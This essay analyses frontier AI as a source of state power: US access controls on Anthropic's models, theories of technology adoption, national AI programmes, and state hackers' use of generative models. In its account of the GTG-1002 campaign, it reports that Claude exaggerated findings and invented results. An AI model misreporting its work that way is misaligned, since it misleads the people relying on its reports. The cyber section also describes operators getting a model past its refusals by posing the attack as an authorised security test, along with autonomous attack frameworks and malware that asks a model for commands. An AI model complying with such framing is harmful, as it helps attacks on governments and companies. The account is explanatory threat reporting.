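In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman argued that global networks can concentrate power, contrary to the hopeful view that they spread it. New users tend to join the service that everyone else already uses, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions capable of using that authority. Banks around the world, for example, send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money, an example of what Farrell and Newman named the "panopticon effect". In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks, an example of what they named the "chokepoint effect".

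Frontier AI fits part of this theory. A few companies in one country serve most of the world's demand for the best models, and in June 2026 the US government used its authority over one of them to cut off every foreign user. But frontier AI is concentrated for a different reason, which is that the models are expensive to make. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a ministry gets the same translation from a model whether or not any other ministry uses it. Customers can therefore leave one at a time, so an AI chokepoint should be weaker and shorter-lived than a financial one.

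The June order was also a poor instrument of coercion, because it hit Americans as hard as foreigners and Washington asked foreign governments for nothing in return for lifting it. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right about the intention, but the capacity to cut off foreign users still exists and is probably getting more precise. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* reports that, days after the order, Anthropic changed its privacy terms so that it could ask users for identification. A company that knows its users' nationalities could shut out one country and keep serving the rest. The best example of coercion that has extracted concessions is the Emirati deal, which relied largely on chips.

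There is still little public evidence of monitoring, but the means for it are now easier to see. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. It has also promised to notify the US government of significant patterns of misuse and to share its threat reports before publishing them. If a foreign agency used Fable for something Anthropic's staff considered an attack, Washington could therefore learn of it quite quickly. These measures fall well short of giving the government routine access to foreigners' questions, and Anthropic has ordinary security reasons for all of them.

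A state can't take full advantage of both monitoring foreign users and cutting them off. If it cuts a user off, it also loses sight of what that user is doing, especially if the user switches to Chinese model weights on machines in the user's own country.

### Do controls drive others towards Chinese models?

The best argument for controls is that they delay other governments' access. Suppose the United States had permanently barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 from June. Other governments could have downloaded a comparable model in November, so the control would have delayed them by about five months. If Washington did the same with every new model, it could keep them several months behind indefinitely. The delay might also grow, because Chinese developers who distil American models would lose some of their material. A few months can be enough for defenders with early access to fix many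 of the security flaws that a new model finds.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accepts that controls can provide "friction and time", but doubts that this makes anyone safe. Moonshot and Z.ai released strong open models within days of the June order. In Lawfare, Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI at all. Others think the controls leave the United States worse off. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries that fear losing access may turn to Chinese products. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers are already looking for "less erratic" suppliers.

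Politicians' complaints about the order are weak evidence that customers are leaving. President Macron of France said that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, who complained that researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had lost a model they were studying or trying out. But the EU kept negotiating for access to Mythos 5 after the order and accepted it when it came. Chinese models were also gaining users before June because they are cheap and free to download, so even if their use has risen since then, the order may not be the cause.

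American controls on encryption failed in the 1990s, and controls on published model weights would probably fail too, because anyone can copy the weights. The precedent is less relevant to closed models. A programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published paper, but nobody can rebuild a closed model such as Mythos that way without a great deal of compute.

Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to a rented model. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000, but kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe, China and Russia spent tens of billions of dollars in total on their own systems, Galileo, BeiDou and a restored GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial leads even friendly states to duplicate a system, because no assurance is fully credible.

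Europeans kept using GPS, however. Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, and an ordinary phone now uses several systems together. On this precedent, most allies will keep buying American models while they pay for a fallback. The June order made the fallback look more urgent. A series of unpredictable orders like it would do more damage than a published policy allies could plan around.

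Governments can obtain a fallback for AI more quickly than Europe obtained Galileo, because Chinese weights are available today. But the fallback also becomes outdated sooner. Europe can use its satellites for a decade or more without anyone's permission, while a government that relies on Kimi will want a newer model within a year and will depend on Moonshot and Beijing to release it.

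## What does a state need besides the model?

A government with a good model still needs chips to run it, staff who can use it and check its work, and agencies willing to change how they operate. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding have each tried to explain why some states gain more power than others from the same technology. Neither developed his theory for generative models, but both theories have fairly clear implications for them.

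### Two theories of who benefits

Horowitz (2010) set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argued that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit. Even the inventor can fail to make the organisational changes. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but battleship officers dominated the navy, and it first used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

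Ding's diffusion theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve many industries but take decades to have their full effect because so many people have to learn to use them. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most from it, even if another country invented it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain by training large numbers of mechanical engineers, who brought better machinery to many industries. *Engines of power*, by Ding and Allan Dafoe, extends the argument to armed forces. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it could not exploit electricity as fully as Britain did because Russia's electrical industry was too weak.

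Horowitz applied his theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He was writing about narrow systems, such as image recognition, but much of his reasoning also applies to generative models. He expected AI to spread quickly if commercial companies developed it and others could copy the software cheaply, and slowly if it needed hardware that few could afford. Generative models fit both descriptions, since high costs keep most states from training a frontier model, but anyone can download a slightly older one. Which states benefit from the older models depends largely on whether they change how their organisations work.

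If this theory is right, agencies are likely to adopt models quickly for work that fits existing jobs. Horowitz's example is Project Maven, a US military programme to analyse drone video with AI, which the armed forces accepted fairly easily because it did not threaten any high-status occupation. Translation and summarising also fit existing jobs. A model that finds flaws in a ministry's network and installs the repairs itself would be more disruptive, because it would change who may alter the network and who is responsible when something breaks. Horowitz also thought AI would appeal to rich countries with small populations, since it lets them replace scarce workers with capital.

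Ding's theory predicts that the states with the most competent users, spread across ministries, companies and hospitals, will eventually gain the most from generative models. One excellent laboratory or hacking unit would not be enough. Ding judged the United States better placed than China because it is more likely to have AI specialists throughout its economy, while China concentrates on leading sectors.

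Horowitz and Ding both argue that inventing a technology does not guarantee an advantage. Their theories differ on how a rich state would fare if it had capable agencies but few skilled people outside them. Under Horowitz's theory, such a state can gain a good deal, at least in particular military uses. Ding's theory predicts that it will fall behind states with a broader base of skills. The difference is partly one of timescale, since an armed force can reorganise in a few years, while an economy takes decades.

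Horowitz's theory is probably the better guide to spying and hacking over the next few years, because a single agency can do the work. Defending a country's networks is closer to what Ding describes, because water companies and town councils run many of them and have to install the patches.

### American agencies and Mythos

Anthropic, the developer of Mythos, is based in the United States, yet many US government agencies could not use the model in the spring of 2026. Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April. The Office of Management and Budget, which helps set technology policy across the government, was studying the model that month but had no plans to give agencies access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

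By June several agencies' chief information officers were complaining about the Office of the National Cyber Director, the part of the White House that coordinates cybersecurity. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter. One described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, and another said that nobody had briefed them on the model. Anthropic had held its own briefings for the officials in early May.

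CISA, which protects civilian government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, but even then it had no clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). Some British officials had access much earlier. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April that the British counterparts of the National Security Agency (NSA) had said they could use the model through Britain's AI Security Institute. These counterparts may be the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, rather than GCHQ's spies.

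CISA lost much of its head start because it got Mythos Preview about two months after the launch. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. CISA therefore had about eleven weeks to use Mythos Preview before attackers could download a similar model.

Earlier access to Mythos would have helped only agencies with enough staff. One of Washington Technology's sources called the model "not some magical silver bullet", because an agency still has to confirm that each reported flaw is real and decide how to respond. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported in October that an Agriculture Department official had called it untenable to have people supervise AI, because the department had lost so many staff.

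The case gives Horowitz's theory some support, since the main obstacles were organisational and the price of the model hardly came up. But it only partly resembles the Royal Navy's. The navy misunderstood what carriers were for, whereas many of these officials knew what they wanted Mythos to do and were waiting for permission. Two months is also a short time by the standards of either theory. The complaints came from anonymous sources, some of them plainly frustrated, and one said the White House office had lobbied for broader access in some cases.

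Experienced officials often say that adoption matters more than technology. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based on interviews with national security leaders (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig compared the armed forces to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". OpenAI sells models to governments, so it has a commercial reason to stress slow adoption. However, its researchers also say the problem may instead be that models are not yet capable enough to change the foundations of national power, in which case better organisation alone would not help much.

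### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that hosts an AI developer may still be unable to use the developer's models as it likes. When Anthropic and the Pentagon were renegotiating a contract in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to restrict its use for mass domestic surveillance and for developing autonomous weapons, according to The Free Press Journal's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Despite Pentagon's 'Supply Chain Risk'*. After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

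The government soon wanted the company's models anyway. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the White House at one point considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from all government systems. By late April it was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was already using Mythos.

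A shortage of chips may explain the exception for the NSA. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reports that American intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips. In 2018 Horowitz expected that running a finished AI system would take far less computing power than training it. That is still true of a single task, but a whole agency's use can exceed its supply of chips.

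The NSA's access was not secure either. In late June, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits on it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

The dispute was still in the courts in November. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. States that depend on rented foreign models have the same worry about the companies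 that supply them.

The American government has found it easier to block a developer than to compel one. In June it took the government hours to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but months of pressure on the company did not get the Pentagon the terms it wanted. The Pentagon had alternatives, and made new deals with other frontier developers. A state that relies on one foreign supplier would be in a weaker position in such a dispute, and couldn't appeal to the supplier's patriotism.

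The US government has since adopted some of the precautions that dependent states might take. In June the president told national security agencies in a memorandum, NSPM-11, to use commercial or open-source models from a variety of suppliers and to keep operational control of the systems they rely on for their missions.

### What national programmes have bought

By mid-2026 the Sovereign AI Index listed 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries. CNAS classes 59% of the projects as infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, 32% as models and 9% as data. Infrastructure made up 80% of the projects launched in the first half of 2026.

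The money is much more concentrated than the projects. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. CNAS finds that 40% of the countries have only one project. These totals include money that governments have announced but not spent, so they are a better guide to what governments hope to build than to what is already running.

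| Programme | Money | Chips and power | Models | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Reportedly about $148 billion since early 2024, at home and abroad | Plan for a 5-gigawatt campus | Falcon | American chips and export conditions |
| EU | Target of €200 billion | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Mainly an infrastructure programme | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
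| India | Eleven projects, the most of any country | Four infrastructure programmes added in early 2026 | Sarvam, Param2 | Foreign capital and chips |
| Japan | With the UAE, nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment | Selected domestic capacity as a fallback | Selected domestic models | Global supply chains |

The UAE has the best chance of buying its way towards the frontier. If it spent $148 billion entirely on frontier-sized clusters, it could buy 29 of them even at $5 billion each. The state accounts for most of the $148 billion. Private AI investment in the country was $4 billion between 2013 and 2025, compared with more than $757 billion in the United States, according to The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026).

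But the UAE has not produced a frontier model, and the United States can still restrict its chips. Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map*, an unsigned online tracker, reports that the first part of the planned campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. If that is right, the country will host a great deal of computing power that American companies run.

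Budgets can also mislead about what a government has bought. The Sovereign AI Index lists Abu Dhabi's government AI cloud, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, at $3.54 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures imply a cost of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, including the equipment around it, so 4,000 chips would cost $120 million to $200 million. The budget presumably covers much more than the machines. Sovereign Fields gives the same $3.54 billion as the value of Stargate UAE, so the figure is probably listed under the wrong project in at least one of the two sources.

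The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion. Its planned "gigafactories" would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips in total. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that SpaceXAI, an American developer, already has about 550,000 at a single site, Colossus 2. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States. The European sites could still run very many copies of an existing model, which may be more useful to most governments than another attempt to train a frontier model.

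India has put more emphasis on use. Sarvam trains models on Indian languages, and Indian programmes deploy them in places such as hospitals and schools. India also has working programmes in all three of the index's categories, as do South Korea, Britain and Taiwan. But it depends on other countries for chips and money. One of its supercomputers, for example, has American processors and Emirati financing.

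Japan wants a domestic fallback in selected areas while remaining part of global supply chains. Sovereign Fields puts the economy ministry's AI budget for fiscal 2026 at 1.23 trillion yen, or about $7.9 billion. That figure needs better confirmation, but it would be enough to build a frontier-sized cluster if Japan concentrated the money on one.

India's programme looks most like what Ding recommends, and the UAE's most like the case where he and Horowitz disagree. In *The new playbook for AI leadership*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Ray, Pan and Brens credit the UAE's rapid progress to state coordination, long-term planning and government capital. These strengths should matter most on Horowitz's theory. AI use also appears to have spread beyond the government. The National cites a Counterpoint Research study that ranked Dubai among the top five cities for AI adoption, ahead of San Francisco.

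None of this settles which theory is right. The Sovereign AI Index counts computers, models and datasets, but not trained staff or the work that agencies do with AI, so a country could rise in the index by buying a data centre that stands half empty. It is also too early to see the effects on national power that Ding's theory predicts, since most of the projects are less than three years old.

The index is better evidence about dependence. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August. Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, is now the base for national projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE.

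### A strategy for smaller states

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that smaller states give up on training frontier models and buy several cheaper kinds of control instead. They describe their cost estimates as rough orders of magnitude.

| What the state secures | Indicative cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic machines to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdrawing its model |
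| Legal control of data, and authority to audit the systems in use | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |
| Models fine-tuned for national languages and priority subjects | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | Companies neglecting local needs |
| Staff who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what the state has |

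Staff could cost more than the machines. If a state spends $50 million on hardware and $20 million a year on staff and testing, after five years it will have spent twice as much on staff and testing as on the original hardware, although it may also have to replace some of the machines by then. A finance ministry that approves only the initial purchase will end up with computers that few officials know how to use.

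Woodward and Rogoyski propose that, for important work, governments rent models from at least two independent suppliers, preferably one in each producer state, and keep an open-weight model in reserve on domestic machines. They also want operators to practise switching to the reserve regularly. Otherwise, when a foreign supplier withdraws its service, a ministry might discover that its software works only with that service, or that the reserve can serve just a fraction of its staff.

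The reserve needs more chips than it takes to hold the model in memory. Two servers with 16 chips have enough memory for Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the same prices as before. Most governments could afford that, but serving a whole administration would take many such groups of chips.

Britain has already adopted much of this strategy. Chatham House describes a government plan that divides computing power into public capacity, private capacity in Britain and capacity abroad through foreign partners. The government has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its AI Security Institute also gives it unusually good staff for testing models. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what a frontier training cluster needs. That is far too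 little to compete at the frontier, but an installation of roughly that size could run a large open model on about 10,000 tasks at once.

Domestic computing hardware can't replace access to the newest closed models, so Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access. A producer state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies before acting, exempt them where possible and offer some remedy if it cut them off. CNAS similarly advises the US government to make access more predictable.

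Such guarantees would probably help with routine decisions, but they would be least reliable in a crisis. In 2026 the US government failed to keep even its own signals intelligence agency supplied. A promise to exempt an ally also depends on whether the developer can tell that ally's users from other users, which Anthropic could not do in June. Few small states have much to offer in return. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments use their other strengths in negotiations, but most countries have nothing comparable to their examples: the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC, and China's raw materials.

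Small states could negotiate as a group and share computers, as European countries already do. If ten of them split the cost of a $100 million to $160 million installation equally, each would pay $10 million to $16 million. Sharing works well when members need the machines at different times. But if an American developer withdrew its models, all ten would need the machines on the same day, so they would have to agree beforehand on whose hospitals and ministries would get access first.

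### Would an older model be good enough?

A fair criticism of this strategy is that it leaves a state permanently behind. Woodward and Rogoyski largely accept this, which is why they call an older model a floor. A state can sort through security logs, decide which repairs to install first and review code without the newest model, but it still has to negotiate for access to frontier models if it wants to match the best-equipped attackers.

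That floor has risen since August. The best open model then was Kimi K3, but by December a state could store the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. This makes the strategy more attractive, though the state's attackers can use the same weights, and the newest American models are still ahead. A state also has to keep replacing its reserve model for as long as developers publish better ones.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a control on software can do harm for months before it fails, and that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Both points seem right, and they answer a possible objection that the danger is exaggerated because people get around software controls and the June order lasted less than three weeks. But the two points justify a modest reserve much better than a large national programme.

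A small state must also weigh other uses for the money. Brookings (2026) warns that "sovereign AI" can become a cover for protectionism and lead governments to build facilities that duplicate others or stand idle. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a state works out where it depends on others, spreads its purchases among suppliers and makes sure it can switch between them. This resembles Woodward and Rogoyski's proposal but emphasizes partnerships more than domestic machines.

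Basic security may be an even better use of the next million dollars. Most successful intrusions still exploit weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, and Woodward and Rogoyski think that fixing these almost certainly buys more protection than training a model. They don't compare basic security with domestic inference, but it is probably the better investment there too for a country whose ministries still run unpatched systems, because a model that finds more flaws is of little use to an agency that can't fix the ones it already knows about.

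A state could start by hiring and training people, who can improve basic security now and run models later. Keeping them is difficult because developers and cloud companies pay far more than most governments, often for jobs in another country. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend incentives for skilled people to stay. If those incentives fail, a small state may find itself paying to train people who leave to work for the foreign companies it was trying to depend on less.

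## How have states used generative models in cyber operations?

Hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have all used generative models, mostly for routine office tasks such as looking up information, writing, translating and fixing code. Since 2025, some have also let models carry out parts of an intrusion. Most of the public evidence comes from the American companies that run the models and from a few Western security agencies.

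### The rise in the autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it plan an attack, act and respond to the results. Security staff originally used such programs to test their own defences. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to these frameworks, combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to other models.

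These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than those of people working without the frameworks, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key, with tools that a typical attacker could already get. They were easy to detect because they generated a lot of suspicious traffic, though the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier. It judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

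The framework that worried officials most was Artex, which a Chinese security engineer published in the summer of 2026. The developer said it was for authorised testing and withdrew it in October, but others had already copied it. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, attackers had used it since at least August against governments, banks, hospitals and defence companies, among others. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Most attacker-controlled copies ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family.

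The FBI followed this on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's required term for AI.) The bureau warned that largely automated campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the agencies they had targeted. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

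It is hard to tell how much of this activity states carried out. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both criminals and states use Artex. The FBI's summary refers only to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". It gives a motive for only one campaign, in which attackers seeking money took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Attackers also reportedly used Artex to breach the European Commission in October, but criminals attack public bodies too. In June the NCSC's chief executive blamed hostile states for 75% of attacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That figure covers attacks of every kind, so it doesn't show what share of the attacks using AI came from states.

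In November, Google's threat analysts said they believe Russian-speaking hackers carried out the first cyberattack in which no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. The hackers' system watched for updates to widely used software, inferred which flaw each update fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google did not name a group or a state. The hackers targeted French media, entertainment and education websites, which looks more like crime than espionage. In the same report, Google described a group linked to China that was building an automated framework, probably for espionage.

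Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026. The increase is probably too large to be chance, but the count includes attackers who used no AI. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the beginning of November, British experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that software companies were finding and fixing. Many AI-written exploits also fail. Within days of two flaws being fixed in PHP, a language that many websites run on, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, but most did not work.

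### What each state has used models for

Groups linked to China appear in the widest range of cases. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* reports that in September 2026 Google described a group that had targeted American academic, medical and military research institutions in line with Beijing's interests. The group ran an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, so it used their computing power and avoided the records that a commercial AI service would have kept.

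Other Chinese groups were still using American services that spring, according to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May. One posed as a security expert to get Gemini to look for flaws in routers and similar devices. Another used Gemini to help write software, probably for managing a relay network, which hides where an attack comes from. A third, which targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, the same kind of disguised access used by companies that distil models. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform for weaknesses.

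Russian groups have used models to disguise malware. Google found that two programs used against Ukrainian organisations contained large amounts of AI-written code that did nothing useful. One of them checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. The extra code makes a program look like an ordinary administrative tool. Earlier, in February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that a group linked to Russian military intelligence had used models to research satellite communications and radar.

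Iran's known uses have mostly involved deceiving people. In September 2026, Google reported that hackers it traced to Iran had used Gemini to make realistic fake images for approaching their targets, letting the model choose details such as the camera angle and studio lighting. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, used models to look for official email addresses in late 2025.

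North Korean groups have used models to spy and to make money. Google reported in May that one group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that assembling so many exploits without AI would have been impractical. Another group used Gemini to gather intelligence on its targets, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. A third researched cryptocurrency, looked for data stored in digital wallets and wrote lures in several languages, according to The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks*.

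North Korea also has workers use false identities to get remote technical jobs at foreign companies and pass their wages to the regime. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that such workers had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the work. The same summer, Microsoft found that applicants were using AI to alter photographs on identity documents and were trying out voice-changing software. North Korea used to spend years training people for these jobs, but some of the workers Anthropic described could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. AI thus helped a poor country that was short of people with these skills, whereas Horowitz had expected it to appeal to rich countries with too few workers.

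In all four countries, hackers mostly used models to do more of what they already did. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) includes a similar judgement, that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals but will probably make them faster and more efficient. By September 2026, using AI no longer made a group unusual. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, assumes in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every hostile group now uses it in some way and has benefited.

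### A campaign run largely by Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign it had detected that September and labelled GTG-1002. It was the first publicly reported case of a mostly autonomous, large-scale cyberattack, and Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

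The operators built a system around Anthropic's coding agent that gave it one task after another. They got the model to comply by describing the attack as a security test carried out for the targets. The agent then explored the targets' networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines, sorted the stolen data and documented its work. People stepped in at only a few points, to make the main decisions.

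Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If staff time was the limit, a team that delegated that much could take on five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because operators had to check the model's results by hand after it exaggerated findings and invented some results. If checking took as much time as 10% of the original work, the team could handle only about three to five times as many targets. These multiples are illustrative. Anthropic's estimate also doesn't measure how much of the skill the model supplied, and people still chose the targets and decided when to go further.

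Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, but nobody knows how many of the same targets a human team would have breached, so the low number doesn't show that the model was a poor hacker. Woodward and Rogoyski cite independent analysts who found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source. In their view, the new elements were the coordination and volume. The campaign is therefore better evidence that a state can use a model to automate ordinary intrusions than that the model gave it a new kind of attack.

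Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic did not name the victims, and security researchers complained that it had not published the technical traces that would let them look for the same attackers elsewhere. But Anthropic could read the operators' instructions and the model's replies, whereas investigators normally have to reconstruct an intrusion from what the attackers leave behind.

A group working for China used an American model even though the developer could watch what the group did. Open models then lagged by six months or more in hacking, so the group may have thought the better model was worth the risk. Stronger open models have since reduced the need for that trade-off.

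### Malware that asked a model for instructions

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported a malicious program that used a language model while it was running. Attackers posing as a ministry official had emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA attributed the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments consider part of Russian military intelligence.

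Malware usually contains the commands it will run on a victim's computer. The program that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL instead contained requests in ordinary language, which it sent to Qwen2.5-Coder, one of Alibaba's open models. It then ran the commands that the model returned, which collected information about the computer and copied documents from it. Google included the program in a November 2025 report on the first malware it had found using AI in this way.

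Commands that vary from one computer to the next could make such a program harder for antivirus software to recognise. But the tasks were simple, and a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. The attackers may have been experimenting. Using the model also added a weakness, because the program relied on a copy hosted by Hugging Face, an American company that could cut off the attackers' access. Defenders could also look for computers contacting Hugging Face unexpectedly.

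The attackers could have avoided this by running the model themselves, since Alibaba had published the weights the previous November. Its 32 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on a good consumer graphics card. The attackers therefore did not need a frontier model or a data centre for this sort of work, and any other government could have done the same.

Google later examined a more ambitious program for Android phones but did not link it to any state. The program sent Gemini a description of what was on the screen, and Gemini returned instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. The operators had prepared for such a loss by designing the program so that they could replace its access keys remotely.

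### What the evidence leaves out

A company sees only the misuse of its own services and whatever its investigators find on victims' networks. If half of the Chinese groups using Claude switched to running Kimi on their own machines, Anthropic would see less misuse, but its records would not show whether those groups had changed models or stopped using AI. Google's discovery of a group running an open model on its victims' computers shows that this is a real problem, because investigators had to find the model on those computers.

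Without records of the requests made to a model, investigators have to infer the use of AI from the code. In its May report, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. Criminals made the exploit and planned to use it on a large scale. Google warned the software's developer, possibly before the criminals could begin. It inferred that they had used an AI model from the exploit's textbook style, many explanatory comments and invented severity score, but it did not think the model was Gemini.

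A skilled intelligence service could remove all of these signs in a few minutes. So although the first known exploit of this kind came from criminals, states may well have developed one earlier, and the same is true of the noisy frameworks of autumn 2026. The public cases come disproportionately from groups that were careless, rushed or unconcerned about being caught, so they probably understate what the best services can do.

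Some errors could exaggerate states' use of AI or its growth. More investigators were looking for AI in 2026 than in 2024, so part of the apparent rise may reflect better detection. Google and Microsoft sell security services, which gives them a commercial reason to emphasise new threats. Bengio and colleagues relied on AI companies' security analyses when they reported in February 2026 that groups associated with states were using AI in cyber operations. By contrast, the NCSC's assessments combine classified intelligence with information from industry, academic work and open sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Outsiders can't check the classified intelligence, but it makes the agency's judgement less dependent on what AI companies choose to publish.

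Investigators often find it harder to establish who was behind an attack than whether the attacker used AI. Russian comments in a program suggest that a Russian speaker wrote it, but not that the speaker works for the state, and someone else could have added the comments to mislead investigators. The choice of model is an even weaker clue. Ukraine blamed Russian hackers for malware that used a Chinese model, which criminals anywhere can also download.

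### The United States and its allies

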